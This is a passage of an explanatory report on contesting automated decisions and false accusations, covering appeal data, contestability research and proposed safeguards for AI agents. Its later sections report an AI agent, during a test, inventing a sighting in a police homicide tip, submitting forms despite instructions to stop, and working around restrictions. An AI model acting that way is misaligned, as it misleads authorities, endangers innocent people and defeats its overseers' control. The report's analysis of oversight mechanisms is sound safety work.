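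Less evidence comes from everyday use. The two-person check in the New Zealand supermarkets must have spared some innocent shoppers, though not all. In Michigan, fraud findings were wrong less often when staff played some part than when the computer acted alone. But the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, and the agency's figures don't show how closely staff had examined the cases.

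## What does a person need in order to prove the system wrong?

If staff checking a match or a debt miss a mistake, the person affected has to prove it. Researchers who study automated decisions distinguish recourse from contestation. Recourse means accepting the decision and changing something to get a better one next time, such as paying off a debt before applying for another loan. Contestation means showing that the decision was wrong when the organisation made it.

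Most research on explaining AI decisions to the people they affect has been about recourse, meaning what a person could change to get a different decision. These explanations are often little help to someone accused of a theft they didn't commit, because that person needs to show that the system made a mistake.

### Why most explanations serve recourse

The usual method of explaining a decision is a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change that would have led to a different result: "You would have got the loan if your income had been $5,000 higher." An algorithm searches for the smallest change that reverses the decision. To give the person recourse, the change should also be one they can make.

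To contest a decision, a person often needs to know whether it depended on traits they can't change, according to Huang and Grote (2026) in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*. For example, employers aren't allowed to reject applicants because of their race or age. An explanation designed for recourse would cover only what applicants can change, so it would leave out both traits, even if race had decided the case.

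*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) points out that organisations also have little reason to give people evidence to use against them. But the paper argues that contestation has been neglected mainly because nobody had defined it precisely enough for computer scientists to work on.

### When is a decision wrong?

Freiesleben and colleagues start from the organisation's own goal. A bank, for example, wants to lend to people who will repay. Let y be 1 if an applicant would repay and 0 if not. The bank can't observe y, so it estimates the chance of repayment from facts about the applicant, x, and lends if the chance is above a threshold, τ.

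| Decision | The bank lends if | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Normatively correct | y = 1 | The applicant really would repay |
| Epistemically correct | p(x) > τ | The true facts make repayment likely enough |
| Actual | p̂(x̃) > τ | The model's estimate, based on the facts in the bank's file, is high enough |

An applicant can contest a decision if it differs from either the epistemically correct one, which is based on her true chance of repaying, or the normatively correct one, which is based on whether she would actually repay. Suppose a bank lends only to people with at least a 0.8 chance of repaying, and a woman's true history gives her a 0.9 chance. The bank's file wrongly includes a stranger's unpaid debt, so the model estimates 0.6 and the bank refuses her. The refusal is epistemically wrong. If she would have lost her job and defaulted anyway, it happens to be normatively correct.

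A counterfactual explanation seldom proves either kind of error. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a model on German credit data and found that it rejected an applicant who had asked to borrow 1,344 but would have approved a request for 1,382. The explanation is useful as recourse, because the applicant could get approved by asking for 38 more, but it doesn't prove that the rejection was a mistake. A larger loan should be harder to get, so the model is wrong somewhere near this applicant, as most models are. But the mistake could be the approval of the larger loan, in which case the bank was right to refuse the smaller one. The model in this example was deliberately crude and was right 68% of the time, while approving everybody would have been right about 70% of the time.

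### What evidence is enough?

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can justify overturning a decision.

Disagreement between equally good models is a good reason to look again at the bank's refusal, but it can't show by itself that the refusal was probably a mistake. Suppose the bank could have trained 100 models that perform equally well, and 70 of them would refuse the woman while 30 would approve her. If she deserves the loan, 70 are wrong about her, and if she doesn't, 30 are, so a model chosen at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong. This guaranteed minimum can never exceed 50%, because it is the share of models in the smaller group.

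A person rejected because of false information needs to see her file and have the system run again with the error removed. Suppose a bank's model rejects a woman because of an unpaid debt. If she proves that the debt belongs to someone else, and the model approves her once the bank removes it, the bank has to admit the mistake or stop trusting its own model. Robodebt recipients similarly used payslips to prove that the system had their income wrong.

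A person can challenge a decision with evidence the system didn't have. If software flags a student's work as cheating, she can show her drafts, handwritten notes and the document's version history. The software's assessment may have been reasonable without them. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that using additional evidence doesn't increase the expected number of wrong decisions, provided that the decision-maker interprets it perfectly. In practice, somebody has to judge how much the drafts prove, and that judgment can be wrong.

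All of this assumes the organisation wants to get the decision right. A school presumably doesn't want to punish honest students, but an agency that profits from penalties, as Michigan's did, has less reason to listen. Freiesleben and colleagues leave open who should provide the evidence or mediate in such cases.

### What counterfactual explanations can and cannot show

Huang and Grote distinguish evidence that is enough to overturn a decision from evidence that is enough to make the organisation review it, and they think people should at least be able to get a review. A counterfactual explanation can help people meet this lower standard. If an applicant learns that he would have got an interview had he been white, with everything else the same, he has good grounds to demand a review.

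Getting the right explanation is difficult. An applicant rejected because of race or sex might also have got the interview with another year's experience, and an employer would rather give that explanation. Characteristics can also matter in combination, so that being white or being a man would have made no difference alone, but being a white man would. With three characteristics there are seven combinations to check, and with ten there are 1,023.

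Even the right explanation may not help someone without specialist knowledge. Huang and Grote imagine a man called Yaojun whose vegan diet leads a hospital model to predict chronic fatigue. Vegan diets can be low in iron, so the prediction seems reasonable. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, which tends to leave people with too much iron. He can challenge the prediction only if he knows how diet, iron and his illness are connected.

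Counterfactual explanations are a poor tool for finding errors in data. In another of their examples, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debts. She would discover the error if the explanation mentioned her debt-to-income ratio, but it might not. Showing her the record and asking whether it is correct would be simpler and more reliable.

Huang and Grote therefore suggest letting people ask the system several questions of their own, with a caseworker to help them choose. They accept that this would be expensive.

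### A right to test the decision

Stewart sets out in detail how such questions could work. An organisation that used an algorithm to turn someone down would have to let that person test it within 30 days. The person could submit up to 50 altered versions of their data and see how the score changed, without seeing the model's code. The organisation would have to keep the version of the model that made the decision. If it had lost that version, the dispute would start with a presumption in the person's favour.

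In Stewart's example, Maria, 58, applies for an engineering job and scores 0.42, below the 0.60 she needs. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71. The employer then has to explain why the year should matter, though Maria doesn't automatically get the job.

Stewart's survey of 168 legal disputes suggests that explanations achieve little without evidence about the system. In four finished cases, people received a detailed explanation but no evidence they could check, and they lost all four. Among people who had evidence, about 93% won, whether the explanation was detailed, vague or missing.

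Four cases are very few, and one researcher classified all 168. The survey is also weak evidence about ordinary disputes, because a settlement generally counted as a success only if it was worth at least $50,000, which excludes most false debts. Robodebt appears as a single success with full access to evidence, though hundreds of thousands of people had no such access when the letters arrived.

Evidence also doesn't help if the law doesn't recognise the claim. In six cases against online platforms, courts examined the algorithms closely, but the people suing still lost. Stewart attributes this to the platforms' legal immunity. Porcha Woodruff's suit had a similar problem, because proof of a bad match couldn't show that the officer had been reckless.

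### Evidence against a false face match

These proposals mostly concern decisions based on facts about a person, such as income or age. Changing those facts doesn't help after a false face match, because the software only compared two pictures. Robert Dillon might learn from a counterfactual explanation that his score would have been lower if his eyes were further apart. That would be true, but he couldn't use it to show that he wasn't in the restaurant.

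A person contesting a facial recognition match would be helped by seeing the probe image, which is the photo that was searched, and the candidate list, which is the set of possible matches the system returned. A New Jersey court ruled that Francisco Arteaga was entitled to see both. The probe image might be too blurred to identify anyone, or it might show someone other than the culprit, as it did in Jason Vernau's case.

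The list would have shown a judge that the software ranked eight photographs above Robert Williams's. A defence lawyer could also ask for a new search with another frame or another algorithm. Williams's absence from the new list would weaken the match, but his presence would prove little, because a close look-alike may score highly with every good algorithm.

At best, this evidence shows that the match is weak. Even if the two faces do look alike, the suspect may be innocent. Freiesleben and colleagues would call such a match epistemically correct, given the pictures, but normatively wrong. Only facts from outside the pictures, such as a scar, a time sheet or a bank record, can settle whether the suspect is innocent.

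An alibi requires no access to the software, but the accused person has to learn the date, time and place of the incident soon enough to find records of where they were. Police and shops could give this information to everyone they accuse at almost no cost.

It is also reasonable to require less evidence from a suspect who wants a review than from one who wants the case dropped. The distance between Dillon's home and the restaurant, for example, was enough reason for police to review the case, even though it didn't prove that he was innocent.

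It isn't clear what Stewart's proposal would add for suspects. The proposal lists criminal justice among the areas where people should get full testing rights, but elsewhere it recommends that an inspector general test the systems used in criminal investigations, with disclosure to the defence once there is a court case. Someone in jail would need the probe image and candidate list much sooner than that.

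### How many people appeal, and how many win?

Nobody publishes appeal rates for false face matches, but American health insurance has some of the best figures on how often people challenge a refusal. Like people who are falsely matched, patients have to challenge a large organisation that holds the records, although a refusal is not an accusation and the figures don't separate decisions by software from decisions by staff.

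Medicare Advantage plans are private insurance, funded by the government, mainly for people over 65. Doctors often need the insurer's approval before treatment. In 2024 patients or doctors appealed 11.5% of refusals, and 80.7% of the appeals succeeded at least in part, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, by the health policy research organisation KFF.

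The success rate was even higher for patients who needed a skilled nursing facility after leaving hospital. The US health department's inspector general examined refusals by 19 insurers in June 2024. Patients appealed 18% of them and won 95% of the appeals, according to HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026).

People who buy their own insurance through the government's marketplaces do much worse. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* reports that they appealed fewer than 1% of refused claims and that insurers upheld the refusal in 66% of those appeals.

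It is tempting to conclude that 95% of the nursing refusals were wrong. But the appeals show nothing directly about the 82% of refusals that nobody appealed. Let a be the share of refusals that people appeal and s the share of appeals they win. If every appeal reaches the right answer, the share of all refusals that were wrong lies between

a × s and a × s + (1 − a)

The lower figure assumes that every refusal nobody appealed was right, and the higher one that all of them were wrong.

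| Refusals | Appealed | Appeals won | Possible share of all refusals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% to 98% |
| Nursing facilities, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17% to 99% |
| Marketplace claims, 2024 | Under 1% | 34% | Under 1% to over 99% |

The share of refusals that are wrong may be far below the share of appeals that succeed, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. In an earlier study, HHS OIG had experts check a random sample of 250 Medicare Advantage refusals from June 2019, and estimated that 13% of refused requests met the coverage rules. About 7.5% of refusals led to an appeal that year. At those rates, about 130 of every 1,000 refusals would be wrong and 75 would lead to an appeal. If 60 of those appeals succeeded, the success rate would be 80%, about six times the error rate, and 70 patients would still be without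 care they were entitled to.

A successful appeal doesn't always mean that the insurer made a mistake. The doctor may have left out a document and sent it later, as KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) notes. Medicare Advantage insurers may also be more willing to grant appeals because any they reject go automatically to an independent reviewer.

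An agency can't show that its system is accurate by pointing out that few people complain. To find the error rate, it has to check a random sample that includes people who never objected.

### Why people don't contest

Many people don't know they can contest a decision. Only 40% of American consumers thought they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or independent medical expert, according to KFF findings reported by MedCity News (2025).

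Those who do know may decide that fighting the decision isn't worth the trouble. Suppose someone receives a false debt of $200, would need ten hours to fight it and has an 80% chance of winning. On average they would save $160, or $16 for each hour spent on hold or looking for old payslips. Paying can be sensible even for someone who is sure they owe nothing, but the agency may then take the payment as a sign that the debt was real.

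Proving that something didn't happen is especially hard. A shopper can prove that she bought cat treats if the shop has kept the footage, but it is much harder to prove that she has never stolen anything there. Records also disappear as employers close, banks delete old statements and shops record over their footage, often before the accused person has heard of the accusation. Short deadlines, such as the ten days or so that Michigan gave people accused of benefit fraud, make this worse.

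An accusation of theft or fraud is also embarrassing. To contest it, people may have to repeat it to an employer, a relative or a stranger at an advice centre. Some would rather go to another shop than do this, so the first shop never learns that its system was wrong.

A lawyer can do much of the work, but few will accept a case about a small debt or an hour's humiliation. Lawyers also help people get evidence. In Stewart's survey, government agencies had at least some evidence about the system in every finished case they brought, while people with few legal resources had none in 9 of their 32.

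Organisations can make it even harder to prove the system wrong. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examines 43 cases in which people challenged an AI system. The organisations denied responsibility, played down the harm, restricted how people could complain, defended the algorithm, withheld information, or delayed and offered small concessions. Pi and colleagues chose well-documented cases, so the study can't show how common each tactic is. They advise people to record the harm early and to argue about their right to a fair procedure, not only about the technology. This is good advice for someone with a false debt, who may find it easier to show that the agency ignored her payslips than that its software is unreliable.

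### Would disclosure help fraudsters?

If a benefits agency explains what makes it suspect a claim, dishonest claimants can avoid those things. Stewart replies that 50 tests would reveal less than 1% of how a typical system behaves, but that could still be enough for a fraudster, who may need only one number. Suppose the agency investigates claims above a secret limit somewhere between €0 and €10,000. A claimant could find the limit to within €10 in ten tests by halving the range each time. Fifty tests would be enough to find five such limits, and a group of fraudsters could share their results.

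Stewart accepts that fraud detection needs more protection. Licensed representatives could examine the system for accused people and tell them only what they need for their case, perhaps after a delay. Agencies could also publish error rates for different groups. For jobs, loans and housing, Stewart would let people run the tests themselves. Stewart cites the American practice of sending matched pairs of applicants to landlords to detect discrimination. This testing has continued since 1968 without the widespread cheating that critics feared.

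Huang and Grote add that people who are already well off are usually better at exploiting such information. Repeated tests could also expose trade secrets or other people's data. But they argue that if only experts may examine a system, the people it is used to judge can no longer defend themselves.

The objection is weaker for most of the people in these cases, because they don't need to know how the system chooses whom to suspect. Deanna Amato needed to know that Centrelink had averaged her income, and knowing this would not have let a cheat change the tax office's figures. An arrested man needs the pictures from his own case. The candidate list contains photographs of strangers, most or all of them innocent, but a court can protect these people by letting only the defence lawyer see it.

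## What do these cases imply for AI agents that act on their own?

Robodebt and Michigan's MiDAS could accuse people without a clerk's involvement, but each could make only one kind of accusation, and only against people in its own files. An AI agent can browse the web, write messages and file forms, so it can accuse almost anyone of almost anything. In July 2026, an agent sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police.

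### The Philadelphia tip

Anthropic, an AI company, was running an automated test in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 had to think up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, the model was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where Philadelphia police collect tips about open homicides. It filled in the form for a real case and submitted it.

The model's message claimed a sighting of "someone matching the description" near a street named on the page. The page contained no description of a perpetrator, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The model also asked police to get in touch but left the name and contact fields blank.

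Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or "submit anything destructive", but it had not ruled out submitting forms. Whoever wrote those instructions was probably thinking of harm like deleted files and didn't consider that the model might make a false statement to detectives.

The tip went into the department's records, and the email announcing it went to spam. The tip never reached the centre that vets them, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

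The tip didn't misidentify anyone, because it named no one and police didn't act on it. It could have done harm if detectives had already suspected someone who lived near that street. The invented sighting would then have looked like independent evidence, much as a witness's choice from a lineup did after a false face match.

### Why it took 81 days

Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. Police say the company told them nine days later, on 7 October, though Anthropic says it was 8 October, when the two sides met.

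The company had a transcript of the test all along. It began reviewing old transcripts in July, starting with its cybersecurity tests and ending with the "lower-risk" ones, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). It was sensible to start with the most dangerous tests, but this order was based on each test's purpose rather than what the model had done in it. A simple search for every form the model had submitted might have found the tip much sooner.

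Anthropic said it told police as soon as it finished its technical review. But Novaknown points out that Anthropic had stopped the test on 28 September. It already knew enough to act, and could have sent police a short warning that day and the details later.

The department called the delay "unacceptable". It also said technology companies must take all appropriate steps to keep their systems from sending false information to law enforcement, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

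### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the tip as one of several cases in which Claude did something it shouldn't have on a real website. The company says these cases had "minimal real-world impact". In Philadelphia, a spam filter and the department's rules for vetting tips kept the impact minimal.

Anthropic attributes most of the cases to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. This doesn't explain the tip very well, since the instructions didn't prohibit using the form. The company's other explanation, that the model seems to have been producing example content with no aim of misleading anyone, is more convincing. But police can't see a model's aims, and the message they received read like a witness statement.

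The company added a validation step for future tests and turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring works. It is also changing how it trains its models. Bot Mutiny reports that the company has built blocking software that stopped all the reported cases in tests. Stopping known cases is a useful minimum, but the software's designers knew those cases in advance, so the result doesn't show how well it would catch a new kind of mistake. Turning off internet access for internal tests also doesn't affect agents that customers run.

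Most of what the public knows about the model's behaviour comes from Anthropic. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, welcomed the disclosure but said it showed the need for independent verification.

### What is different about an agent

**One mistake can happen many times.** If a company's agents send 100,000 messages a day and one in 10,000 contains a false accusation, they will make ten false accusations a day. Agents that run on the same model may also make the same mistakes. If two agents each misread a document once in 100 times and their errors are independent, both will be wrong about once in 10,000 times. If the same confusing sentence misleads both, they could both be wrong nearly once in 100 times. An investigator who treated their reports as independent evidence would then be far too confident.

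**There may be nobody to question.** A detective can ask a witness how far away she was standing, but the Philadelphia message did not come from anyone who had been on the street. Its contact fields were blank, which would have prevented police from finding that out.

**Several companies may share responsibility.** One company may train the model, another build the agent and a third use it to check its customers for fraud. In Philadelphia, Anthropic filled all three roles, which should have made the error unusually easy to trace. Pi and colleagues found that the outcome of a challenge depends partly on whether people can attribute the harm to someone, and they advise mapping the supply chain early. A person with a false debt can hardly do that if the companies' contracts are secret.

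**Other software may treat an agent's claim as fact.** An agent's note that a customer "may have" committed fraud could become a fraud marker in a database that another agent checks when deciding whether to open an account. Something similar happened without AI agents when Maryland police forces shared the false match with Kimberlee Williams.

### Proposals and the evidence for them

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) argues that making agents safer also requires shared systems outside the agents, much as online shopping depends on secure web connections. Chan and colleagues want these systems to link actions to whoever is responsible, shape how agents deal with others, and detect and undo harm. The table compares several such mechanisms with the earlier cases.

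| Mechanism | Earlier failure it addresses | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the agent and its operator | Shoppers didn't know whether the shop or Facewatch had made the mistake | Proposal, with early technical use |
| Recording the source of each claim | Maryland police weren't told that a face search had produced Williams's name | The cases show the need; untested as a remedy for agents' accusations |
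| Notice to the accused person | Deanna Amato learned of her debt when the government took her tax refund | A legal duty in some areas, such as US credit decisions; a proposal for agents |
| Confirmation before an irreversible action | Michigan's computer issued fraud findings by itself | Findings were wrong less often when staff took part, though the cases may have differed |
| Undoing actions and recalling statements | A school principal acted on a gun alert that reviewers had cancelled | EU law has a similar duty for personal data; a proposal for agents |
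| A contact with power to correct | The detective who knew Porcha Woodruff was innocent couldn't cancel the warrant | The cases show the need; a proposal for agents |
| Incident reports | Robodebt recipients couldn't find earlier rulings against the scheme | Laws exist, but mostly for much larger harms |

### Identifying the agent

Chan and colleagues propose giving an agent an ID that is linked to a person or company and that outsiders can check. On the web, an operator can add a cryptographic signature to each request, as OpenAI does for its ChatGPT agent. If Anthropic had signed the requests in its test and the tip site had checked for signatures, police could have recognised the message as software output and known whom to call.

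American courts already consider whether police can trace a tip. In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), the Supreme Court ruled that an anonymous call did not by itself justify searching a teenager for a gun. In *Navarette v. California* (2014), it accepted an anonymous emergency call as grounds for stopping a driver, partly because the emergency system can help trace callers who lie.

But tip lines let people stay anonymous for good reason. A frightened witness might use an agent to write her message, and an agent ID that revealed her name could put her in danger. The ID could instead name only the company running the agent, and the company would disclose the user's identity if a court ordered it to.

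Dishonest operators can leave out the signature, and a website can't assume that every unsigned message comes from a person. Identifying the operator may not be enough either. Pi and colleagues give the example of Clearview AI, which hasn't complied with European data protection fines and has no office or assets in the EU.

### Recording where a claim came from

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that companies keep records of their agents' actions and tool use and make them available to investigators. For an accusation, the record should also show the source of each statement. In the Philadelphia message, the street came from the web page, but the sighting had no source. If the form had required a source for each statement, it would have been obvious that the sighting lacked one.

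The model shouldn't fill in this record itself, because a model that makes up a sighting can also make up a source for it. Instead, the software that runs the agent can record which page or file the agent had opened and attach a link. A reader still has to check that the page supports the claim. Anyone who copies the claim into a report also needs to keep the source attached, which the Maryland police failed to do.

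Somebody has to look at the records, too. Anthropic's transcripts contained the whole tip, but it took the company ten weeks to find it.

### Telling the accused person

An agent that reports someone for fraud could send that person a notice with the accusation, its source and a way to reply. The FTC required Rite Aid to do something similar with any later system, but the pharmacy chain closed before there was much evidence of how well the requirement worked. Notice is most useful before anyone acts on the accusation, while the person can still find a receipt or an alibi.

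The agent may not know how to reach the person it accuses, however, and a letter to an old address could reveal the accusation to a stranger. A notice can also warn someone who really is committing fraud. Police should decide when to tell a suspect about a murder tip, but there is much less reason for secrecy about an unpaid bill or a closed account.

### Waiting for confirmation

An operator can have an agent prepare an action and wait for a person to approve it. In one Anthropic test, Claude had to fill in forms and stop before the last step, but several times it submitted the form because it expected another confirmation page, Novaknown reports. An instruction to stop is therefore not enough, and the browser or other software the agent uses should block the submission until someone approves it.

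Anthropic's agents also submitted 20 visa applications through a US State Department form, according to a New York Times report that Novaknown cites. All 20 were incomplete, and the department processed none. As in Philadelphia, the organisation receiving the forms prevented further harm.

Checking every message would take too long. If a company's agents send 2,000 messages a day and each check takes two minutes, checking them all takes about 67 hours, a day's work for at least eight people. If only 1% of the messages accuse an identifiable person or go to an authority that could act against one, checking just those takes 40 minutes. But the right 1% is hard to pick out. "Destructive" was too vague a test, and a filter that looked only for names would have missed the Philadelphia tip.

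Reviewers also miss errors, especially when they already know the software's answer. A made-up sighting can sound plausible, so the person approving it needs to see where it came from as well as what it contains.

### Undoing actions and recalling statements

*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes letting people check an agent's action after seeing the result and undo it if necessary. Where an action can't be undone, the system would limit the damage the agent could do. Chan and colleagues likewise propose rollbacks, which would reverse or cancel an agent's actions. Undoing actions could work well for a changed database entry or a payment the bank hasn't yet completed.

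A false accusation is harder to undo because people may have read it, copied it or acted on it. A recall would have to work more like this:

1. The operator keeps a list of everyone who received the statement.
2. It sends each of them a signed withdrawal that identifies the statement and explains what was wrong.
3. They correct their own records and send the withdrawal to anyone they passed the statement to.
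4. Each recipient confirms that they have done so.

The third step is the weak point. If the accusation has passed through three organisations in turn, and each has a 90% chance of forwarding the withdrawal, the withdrawal has only a 73% chance of getting through all three.

Article 19 of the GDPR already requires part of this procedure. An organisation that corrects or deletes personal data must inform everyone to whom it disclosed the data, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The person can also ask who those recipients were. But Article 19 doesn't require recipients to confirm that they have acted. Pi and colleagues recommend treating implementation of a promised change as a separate stage that needs continued pressure, which is good advice here too.

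People could also use recalls to hide evidence. A guilty person might forge one, or a company might recall a statement that embarrassed it. Recipients should therefore check the signature, mark the statement as withdrawn and keep a restricted copy, which a wrongly arrested person may later need in court.

### Someone who can correct the mistake

A contact point is useful only if the person answering can suspend the accusation, correct the record and start a recall. Ian Clayton heard a recording when he rang Facewatch, and a friendly chatbot that couldn't do those things would have left him no better off.

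When several companies are involved, the one that receives the complaint should have to pass it to the right place and remain responsible for the answer. Otherwise the model's developer can blame the customer's instructions while the customer blames the model. The rule would cost companies money, and they would need a way to reject false complaints, because fraudsters would also want accurate records about themselves suspended.

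### Would anyone have to report a false accusation?

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest AI models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. These include death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and certain cases in which a model deceives its own developer. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, which is far more harm than a false tip to police would cause.

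New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has a shorter deadline (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). It also applies to critical safety incidents, so one false accusation probably wouldn't count under it either.

The EU's AI Act is more promising because its definition of a "serious incident" includes a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights. That might cover a false accusation that led to an unlawful arrest. The duty to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems will probably have little effect before December 2027, when the delayed rules are due to apply. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

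| Law | Deadline | Would one false accusation count? |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Almost certainly not |
| New York, RAISE Act, from 2027 | 72 hours | Probably not |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Usually 15 days, less for the gravest incidents | Possibly, if it breached someone's fundamental rights |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code suggests 15 days for breaches of fundamental rights | Possibly, on the same condition |

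If these laws had covered the Philadelphia tip, Anthropic's nine days would have met the 15-day deadlines but missed New York's. None of the deadlines would have shortened the ten weeks before that, because they generally start only when the company learns of the incident. The reports also go to government agencies, not to the person accused. California exempts the reports from its public records law, so the accused couldn't use it to get a copy.

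A register of smaller incidents and near misses could reveal an error that keeps happening to different people. Journalists and projects such as the public AI Incident Database now do much of this work. Pi and colleagues drew on the database for their study of 43 disputes. Their coders disagreed about 12 of the cases, mainly because the second coder found evidence that the first had lacked. If researchers have trouble establishing the facts of well-documented cases, a person who has only one strange letter to go on will have more trouble.

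A register might also lead companies to report every trivial mistake to protect themselves, or to stop looking for mistakes they would have to report. Confidential reporting could reduce the second problem, but then the public would learn less.

### Agents that help people appeal

Agents can also make it easier to fight a false accusation. Services such as Fight Health Insurance and Counterforce Health already use AI to draft appeals against insurers' refusals. A similar tool could help someone with a false benefit debt to request her file, sort her payslips by fortnight and write to the agency before the deadline.

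An agent could save people much of the work of appealing. Someone with an 80% chance of overturning a false $200 debt can expect to gain $160, or $16 an hour if the appeal takes ten hours. If an agent reduces the work to one hour, the gain rises to $160 an hour. Even if the agent's letter is worse and the chance of success falls to 60%, the gain is still $120 an hour. Many people who now pay debts they don't owe might decide to appeal.

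These tools need testing too. DoNotPay, which began by helping people contest parking tickets, advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer, and DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 to settle. An appeal that includes an invented payslip or court ruling could make an honest person look like a fraudster.

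Rules meant to control agents could make it harder for them to help people appeal. Once agents have to identify themselves, an insurer or benefits agency could refuse to deal with them and insist that people fill in its forms themselves. A law that requires identification could also forbid organisations from rejecting an appeal just because an agent prepared it.

### Privacy and the limits of the comparison

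Detailed logs would contain a lot of private information. An agent helping with a disability appeal might read medical records, bank statements and messages to a lawyer, and anyone who broke into the logs or obtained a court order for them could read that material. Deleting logs quickly would protect the user, but Anthropic found the Philadelphia tip after 72 days, so a company that deleted its logs after 30 days could not have found it. One compromise is to delete most of the log early and keep only messages sent to outsiders, with their sources and recipients.

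It is also unclear how much we can learn about agents from the earlier cases. A face search does one narrow task, so a laboratory can measure how often it returns the wrong person, but an agent can make a false statement about anything, and no single error rate would describe it. Novaknown cites Al Jazeera's description of the Philadelphia tip as the first known case of an AI sending a false tip to the authorities. The tip came from a test that few ordinary users would set up, and one case can't show how often agents will accuse people falsely.

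Agents may be easier to correct than people in one respect. Shop staff and police officers often failed to record how they had used a face match, but Anthropic could recover the exact words its model had sent to the police.
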